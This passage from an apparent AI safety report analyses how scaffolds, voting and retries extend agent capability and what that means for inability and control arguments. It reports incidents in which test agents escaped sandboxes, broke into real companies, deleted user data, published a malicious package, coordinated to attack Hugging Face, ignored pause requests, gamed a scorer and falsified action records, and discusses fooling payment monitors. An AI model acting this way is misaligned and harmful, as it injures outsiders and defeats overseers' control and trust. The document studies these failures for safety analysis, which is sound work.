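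## How much can scaffolds, tools and checking add to the same model?

Better instructions are the simplest way to get more out of a model without retraining it. Developers can also add to its scaffold, and each addition deals with a different kind of failure:

| Addition | Failure it repairs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | The agent loses track of earlier decisions | A false note stays in the record and misleads later steps |
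| Tests and tools | The agent doesn't notice an error | No test covers the error |
| Checkpoints | The agent can't undo an error | The error was in the plan, or has already affected someone else's system |
| Splitting the task and voting on each step | Random slips | Every copy of the model makes the same mistake |
| Teams of agents | The work is too long for one agent | A garbled message sends the whole team off course |

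Keeping notes outside the model's context helps only if the notes are accurate. Wang and colleagues warn about summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". One scaffold they describe avoids this by updating its task record only with facts it has confirmed in the environment. Shorter notes can help too. A method called ACON, which refines its summarising rules based on past failures, cut the peak amount of text by 26% to 54% and raised success on three sets of tasks.

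A checkpoint is a saved state to which the agent can return. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that returning to a point just before the original fault would have been enough to recover in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have gone wrong again. Returning to a checkpoint also can't reverse a payment. In one benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried an action after losing its confirmation duplicated it in 53% of trials.

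Teams can divide work that is too long for one agent, but they introduce new errors. In 10 of the failed runs, a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, and the agents doing the work never saw the real question. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Chains and hierarchies succeeded about 3% of the time, while teams without a hierarchy still succeeded 53% of the time because information could reach an agent by another route.

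### Voting on every step

An agent with a 10% chance of error on each of 100 steps succeeds only about 0.003% of the time if a single error ruins the task. Now suppose three copies of the model propose each step independently and the scaffold takes the majority answer. The step is right if at least two copies are right:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The chance of getting all 100 steps right is then $0.972^{100}$, or about 6%. Five votes raise it to 42%.

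But copies of one model often make the same mistake, because they had the same training and may be reading the same ambiguous instruction or false note. The last column below keeps the error rate at 10% but assumes that one error in ten is shared, so each step has a 1% chance that every copy gives the same wrong answer.

| Votes per step | All errors independent | One error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
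| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 42% | 19% |
| 9 | 91% | 35% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% |

The scaffold cannot raise the success rate above $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, however many votes it collects. Voting also lowers accuracy on any step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The votes have to be taken at each step, because only 0.003% of complete attempts at this task are right, so a few complete attempts would almost never include a correct one.

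Adding a second reviewer helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, both miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 16% when the second misses 80% of what the first missed. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% of legitimate payments, while a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9%.

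### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step voting to an extremely long task, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone did well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

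Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text). It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call. With this scaffold, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, got every move right.

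If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right, $k$ is the lead required and $s$ is the number of steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

$$P = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

This assumes independent errors and, as a worst case, that all wrong answers to a step are the same. In the 100-step example, a required lead of three gives an 87% chance of success and uses about 3.7 votes per step on average. That is far better than a fixed five votes, because the scaffold collects extra votes only when the copies' answers differ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly GPT-4.1 mini's rate on short answers, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of completing the million moves and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

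Errors in this puzzle were close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, it got no position wrong in both runs. In the full run, however, some positions were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, which suggests that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

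Voting barely helped in the adding experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. It helped more with the Tower of Hanoi, probably because each call started from a correct position, without a long record of earlier answers that might contain mistakes.

The puzzle is about as favourable a case as possible. Somebody had already found the strategy and divided the work into steps. Each step had one correct answer under that strategy, everything the model needed fitted into a short prompt, and the position changed only when the model moved a disk. The researchers also knew every correct answer, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose the lead accordingly. They supplied the strategy deliberately, to test execution separately from planning, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary test, agents divided up a task themselves and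 voted on how to do it. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has a known procedure.

### Why noticing errors matters most

Most projects can't be reduced to steps that a model almost always gets right, so errors will get through and the agent will have to repair them. Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much this matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still repair, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ and fails with probability $b$. If $c_t$ and $x_t$ are the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated after $t$ steps, then

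$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t$$

They illustrate it with $q = 3\%$ and $b = 5\%$. The table adds some other cases for comparison, all with the same $b$.

| Agent | New errors per step ($q$) | Recovery per step ($r$) | Runs not failed after 100 steps | Step by which half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 3% | 0 | 11% | 44 |
| Makes half as many errors | 1.5% | 0 | 31% | 68 |
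| Makes a fifth as many errors | 0.6% | 0 | 62% | 137 |
| Recovers from errors | 3% | 25% | 64% | 154 |

A one-in-four chance of recovery at each step helps slightly more than a fivefold cut in errors. Poor detection limits recovery. If an agent has only a 5% chance per step of noticing an error, then its chance of recovery per step, $r$, can't exceed 5% even if every repair works, and only 31% of runs survive 100 steps.

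Real agents often have the evidence they need and don't use it. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind the error, so the same problem came back. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that a good repair saved. Claude, which did the annotation, judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, but nobody has rerun the agents with such a reviewer to test this.

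Rahman and colleagues measured what a separate checker adds when the agent's own model stays the same. The agent made several attempts at each task, and the small model they had trained to find mistakes chose the best one. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, cutting failures by almost half. It rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on software bugs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis, a field in which the checker had no training.

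### Three long projects

By mid-2026, developers were combining these additions on projects that would take people months or years. In August, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The agents finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Anthropic's newest models later proved the theorem in 30 hours.

The first attempts had failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, describes the map as a tree of statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. The map served as both external memory and a way to divide the work. Anthropic doesn't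 say whether the failed attempts used the same model, so the scaffold may not account for all of the improvement.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote while the agents were working was the one-line statement of the goal, and they commented occasionally on priorities. But the agents relied heavily on work people had already done. They followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, built on a large library of existing Lean mathematics, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

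Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could still have wasted days trying to prove one, so other agents usually checked each statement first. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma based on an argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a specific case. The agents were also poor at forecasting (a step they had estimated would take "weeks" took just over two hours), but forecasting errors could not make Lean accept an invalid proof.

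Even a proof checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since patched, that let a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. Anthropic had its own proof of the theorem rechecked with two independent external checkers.

People were more involved in the next project, which formalized the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The theorem's original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians spent 24 days directing dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, eight of them for mathematics. The team gave the agents an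 initial blueprint based on 139 papers and books, but one published argument turned out to have a problem, so the proof had to take another route.

The third project was in software. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude had translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A translation can be checked against the original program, since both should do the same thing.

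### Would a harmful project gain as much?

All three projects had an existing proof or program to follow and an easy, reliable way to check each piece. A failed attempt wasted only computing time, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. The projects are strong evidence that agents can now sustain very long work under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about projects that lack them.

Some parts of a harmful project, such as a break-in, give clear feedback. An agent that copies itself can test the copy by asking it a question, and a research agent can time a training run. Scaffolds should help with these parts about as much as with ordinary software work. They can help much less with covert sabotage, or with judging whether a research question is worth asking.

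Voting can help even when an action is irreversible, because the copies of the model vote before anyone acts. It would catch a mistyped command, but it would be much less likely to catch a false belief about what a security team monitors, because the copies would probably share that belief. On a developer's own computers, the extra calls would also give monitors more to look at, which wouldn't be a problem for an open model running elsewhere.

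Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into tiny steps would make AI safer. Each agent would see only a small part of the task, which makes it easier to restrict and audit, and developers could use small models that are less dangerous in themselves. That is reasonable if a responsible developer controls the scaffold. But the same result means that someone less responsible could use a small, cheap model to carry out a long plan supplied by a person or a stronger model. A safety argument based on what one model can do alone would not cover this risk.

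### Testing with a plain scaffold

An inability argument has to cover any scaffold that somebody might realistically use, so testing with a plain one can be misleading. In the three-state example, an evaluator whose scaffold gave no useful feedback would find that half the runs had failed by step 44. Someone who gave the same model good tests could get to step 154 before half the runs failed. Anyone who had judged the Fermat agents by their first attempts would have concluded that they couldn't do the job.

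A poor scaffold can also cause failures that look like the agent's own. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs in a public collection and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the failure is attributed in the collection to an agent other than the one whose request was rejected. An evaluator who counted those runs as evidence of inability would have mistaken a software fault for a limit of the agent.

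Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much comes from the scaffold. There is therefore no standard correction for a weak scaffold, and the right allowance for missed ability ($e$ in the inability argument) depends on the task. It should be large where the task has reliable checks that are easy to run and the evaluator's scaffold didn't use them. It can be smaller where the task gives little feedback, because a better scaffold would have less feedback to use.

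The scaffold evaluators should assume also depends on who would build it. If the threat is a person misusing a model, they should assume that someone skilled has spent months improving the scaffold and that the prompt already contains a plan. An AI acting on its own would have to build its scaffold or bring one with it, as the agents in Palisade's replication tests did.

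## When do retries make up for unreliability?

Running an agent again is easier than building it a better scaffold, and anyone with a budget can do it. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, however the earlier tries went, the chance that all $k$ tries fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This assumes that failures are independent and have no consequences.

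Retries help less when attempts on the same target fail for the same reason, as they may. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time on one target in ten and never on the others. The average success rate is 2%, but retrying on a randomly chosen target can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

Failures may also be costly. Suppose each failed try has a probability $d$ of ending the whole effort, perhaps because somebody notices. The agent then reaches a further try with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, and adding up its chances on every possible try gives

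$$p + p(1-p)(1-d) + p\big[(1-p)(1-d)\big]^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

| Situation, all with a 2% success rate on one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent and free | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Only one target in ten can ever yield | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the effort | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the effort | 4% | 4% | 4% |

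### How often tries fail together

In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted 290 very hard maths problems 32 times each. A single run solved 29%. If every problem had been equally hard and the failures independent, two runs would have solved 50% between them and eight would have solved 94%. Two runs actually solved 35%, eight solved 43%, and all 32 together solved 46%. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

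Other models didn't help much. Adding every run that Epoch AI had on file raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%, and more than one model or set of runs had solved most of those problems.

If a model fails a problem 100 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. In an example from Epoch AI, a model with a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, and would need 709 tries for an even chance of solving it.

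When repeated tries at a task tend to fail together, they also tend to succeed together. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed customer-service tasks 61% of the time and succeeded on all eight tries for 25% of the tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have done so for 2%.

Most sets of tasks fall between equal difficulty and a clean split into possible and impossible tasks. If success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ tries would be $1/(k+1)$. Solving 99% of the tasks would take 99 tries, compared with seven if every task had a 50% success rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derive the general rule that the gains from retrying depend on how many tasks have a success rate close to zero,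 because those are almost the only ones left after many tries.

One model's limit is a poor guide to the next model's. Part of GPT-5's limit may have come from faulty questions, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. But on the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Scores on the benchmark's hardest tier rose even faster. Before the correction, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of it, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI later reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

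Shared failures also protect a particular target much better than they protect targets in general. In the example where nine targets in ten never yield, someone who would accept any target could try 100 different ones once each, and the chance of at least one success would again be 87%.

### Longer tries or more of them

For retries to help, each attempt has to be long enough for the task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, describes tests with limits of up to 50 million tokens per run. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

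AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred attempts of one million tokens each would presumably all have failed, and an evaluator might have blamed the model instead of the token budget.

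For the strongest models in the July study, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated 80% horizon on short cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. A developer who made the inability argument after testing only at the smaller budget would have to allow for the tests greatly underestimating the model's ability. AISI warns that the effect of a larger budget may be weaker outside cybersecurity, and that METR's results suggest it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

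*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any one found a correct answer. On average across six models, splitting the tokens this way raised success from 67% to 70% on software bugs, from 66% to 72% on work in a computer terminal, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects.

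Newer models gained less from splitting a long run into short ones. On a small set of 12 maths problems, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An agent can build on what it has learned during a long run, but it loses that knowledge when it starts again.

Feedback can make a second try better than the first. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. With independent tries, it solved 80% of them on a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% on 5,000, so the extra tries didn't help. When it could see feedback and revise its work, its success rate rose from 58% to 93% with the same increase in budget.

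However, telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't always make retries work. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whenever a submission was wrong. On software bugs, 99% of the failed runs with this feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

### Recognising a success

Retries help only if someone can tell which try worked. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, and the search stops at the first result it accepts. An agent with a 2% success rate would then end with a correct result at most 17% of the time, however many tries it had. The formula is the same as for costly failures, except that $d$ is now the share of wrong results the checker accepts, because accepting a wrong result also ends the search.

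The gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam somewhat overstates how much retries would help in practice, because they had an answer key and a person asking a model a new expert question wouldn't. The smaller gains on software are more realistic, since a programmer can check an answer by running the code. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks but not on the one made up of software bugs.

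### What a failed try costs

In money, failed tries are often cheap:

| Task | Model | Cost of one try | Cost of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $119 |
| Short AISI cybersecurity tasks, with up to 50 million tokens | Several | about $10 | about $1,000 |
| "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $4,600 |
| "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $8,500 |
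| Rebuilding a program that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks | Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 | $25,100 |
| A 19-day run on a larger program | Not named | $2,600 | $260,000 |

The costs for "The Last Ones" come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and those for rebuilding programs come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. A low price doesn't help if the model can't do the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, made less progress on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

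Irregular proposed a better measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all tries divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a try and a 2% success rate, a success costs $500 on average. Giving each try a larger budget lowers this figure at first, because more tries succeed, but eventually raises it by prolonging tries that have already gone wrong.

Anthropic ran a test in October 2025 that shows how low a useful success rate can be. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. None had known vulnerabilities, and each agent found two new ones. GPT-5 succeeded on only about one contract in 1,400, but its exploits were worth $3,694 and its search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. An evaluator who tested it on 50 of those contracts would probably have seen no successes.

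Retries are highly effective for this kind of cyberattack. Each attempt costs little, it is clear whether a theft has moved the money, and there are many targets. Failure on one contract is also weak evidence of whether an agent will fail on another.

Covert sabotage is close to the opposite case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, includes "secret keeping" and "careful and decisive action" among the abilities relevant to its threat model. A saboteur that fails visibly may lose its access, and so may every other copy of the same model. It often can't tell whether it has succeeded either, because it doesn't know what reviewers have noticed. (Some sabotage fails harmlessly, as when a planted flaw has no effect and nobody spots it, so $d$ may be well below 100%.)

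The formula that accounts for detection assumes that attempts happen one after another. If 100 copies of an agent all acted at once, detecting one wouldn't stop the rest. If each copy had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would again be 87%, even if defenders detected half of the failures. Detection therefore offers much less protection against a quick, irreversible harm than against one that must stay hidden afterwards.

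Even when tries come one at a time, a high $d$ protects well only while the agent is poor at the task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten tries and a harder range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. At a 30% success rate, an agent would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries if failures never ended the effort. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the effort, the agent would eventually succeed 46% of the time, or 75% of the time at a 60% success rate.

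Those values of $d$ are only illustrations, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure how much harm a failure does either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower an average success rate equally.

### Which success rate a safety argument should use

An inability argument should normally count a task as solved if any of many tries succeeds, as if a perfect judge picked the best one. There should be as many tries as the attacker in the threat model could make, each with enough tokens to finish. This method gives the highest success rate, so if that rate is low enough, the rates from other methods are too. METR's time horizons are based on average success over repeated runs, which is a one-try rate, so they can understate the risk from threats that allow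 retries. RepliBench, the self-replication benchmark, took the more cautious approach of counting one success in ten tries as a pass.

If success at a harmful task is hard to recognise, a developer could justify using a lower success rate, the one an attacker would reach after many tries with the best checker they could realistically have. The developer would also have to test that checker, because a better one could appear without any change to the model.

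The one-try success rate is the right measure for a project that a single visible failure would end. But if the project would end because somebody is watching, the developer is relying on monitoring, whereas an inability argument is supposed to hold without it. The claim then belongs in a control argument, which needs its own evidence about how often monitors catch failed attempts and how quickly anyone responds. A developer can count the consequences of failure towards inability only when they come from the task itself, for instance when a failed try uses up something the agent cannot replace.

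One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack. The model reached only step 17 on average but completed the whole attack once in ten tries. NIST took that success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

Showing that a model can't do something takes far more testing. To keep the chance of success over 100 independent tries below 1%, $p$ must be below about 0.01%. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a success, or $300,000 per task at $10 a run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to reduce this cost by predicting success over as many as 1,000 tries from up to about 100 per problem. Such forecasts are least certain for tasks the model has never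 solved, because a small sample of failures is consistent with a success rate of either zero or one in 1,000.

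## What harm have agents done without long, reliable autonomy?

Attackers have already used an agent that often fails. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude automated 80–90% of the intrusion work against about 30 targets, according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). The group breached a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

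Claude also invented some of its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It was a smaller obstacle in this attack because the people supervising the agent could check its findings. They also had 30 targets, so they could fail at most of them and still succeed at a few. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from cyberattacks to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

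The cases from 2026 are a better test of the safety margin, because nobody was steering the agents towards their victims.

### Four security tests that reached real companies

Claude models entered outsiders' systems during four of Anthropic's security tests in 2026. Each test told the model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. A single agent worked alone in each run, for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's September assessment describes what happened:

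| Model | Trouble with the assigned task | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | It took over an outside machine and read one person's private information | It used up its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | It attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user records | It lost access |
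| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software repository | It published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | It broke into neighbouring systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run is hard to reconcile with the idea that unreliable agents are safe. The model settled on its plan within about 70 actions but needed more than 1,300 more to publish the package. It spent much of that time trying to open an account, which takes most people a few minutes. It looked for a free phone number to register with, failed, tried to find money to pay for one, failed again, and eventually found a way to register without one. The model could keep trying because nobody was watching and the failed attempts had no consequences, and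 it needed to succeed only once. An evaluator who saw only this part of the run might have judged the model very poor at practical tasks.

None of this required a long, secret plan. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), also describes the break-in techniques as basic.

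### When errors cause the harm

In the two Opus cases, the agent's errors led to the harm, whereas an inability argument treats such errors as protection. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company. If it had found the flag on the assigned target, it would have had no reason to look elsewhere.

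In its reasoning, the model described the website and its 433 users as real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and the test network could reach the site. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it deleted a user's account. Anthropic later replayed parts of that run and asked the model whether it had authorisation. It said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. The model could evidently work out that it should stop, but it raised ownership or authorisation in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

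The early version of Opus 4.6 made a simpler mistake when it changed a network setting, which made its target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. A human contractor would have called someone for help, but the agent kept looking for the flag and broke into a stranger's machine.

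Permission to stop might have prevented some of the damage. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Either a more reliable agent or a weaker one might have done less harm in these cases. To do this kind of damage, an agent needs the skill to enter a poorly defended system and the persistence to keep trying for hours, but not the judgement to notice that the job has gone wrong. An agent that acquires skill and persistence before judgement can therefore become more dangerous as it improves, even while it still fails at most long projects.

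### Recklessness and discounted evidence

In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its own prompts had told the models they had no internet access. It revised that view in September after studying the records more closely, and diagnosed two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, in which they kept pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

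To test for bias, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the agent's reasoning often did not address it. But for 72% of the agent's actions, its reasoning described the output as part of a simulation.

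To test for recklessness, Anthropic edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then replayed it from there. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged in 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

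Anthropic also tried reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

In ordinary work, an agent that drifts from an instruction tends to leave the job unfinished or do it wrong. Here, the instruction limited what the agent could attack, so the same weakness made it more dangerous. The drift also resembles the self-conditioning found in the adding experiment.

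The internal research model stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the next ten actions from the same point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would reach an even chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

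Newer models do better, but not well enough to rule out serious harm. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

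### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved hundreds of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, mostly on an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

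Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They relied heavily on AI to analyse the material because there was far too much to read, so some of their more detailed counts are uncertain.

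The agents made up for one another's limits. One wrote up its research for a later agent, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents that had little chance of passing their own tasks ran experiments that could crash their runs, and some runs did crash. The group kept what these agents had learned, so it lost very little when an attempt failed. Wijk and colleagues judged that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones alone, so a time horizon measured on single agents would not have captured what the group could do.

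The agents were not especially well organised. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One hesitated because attacking Hugging Face would do unauthorised harm, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The agents also attacked Hugging Face because of a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. During the attack, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

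On 4 July, before the runs that led to the attack began, earlier agents at OpenAI accidentally overloaded an internal service that supplied software packages, and it went down.

This incident comes closer to sustained, covert work than Anthropic's four do. The agents kept a shared project going for days and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. The agents had no secret plan against OpenAI, but an agent with such a plan could use the same skills.

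Limits on how long the agents could keep working may have reduced the damage. Many runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July. Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to discover their activity.

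### What kept the damage small

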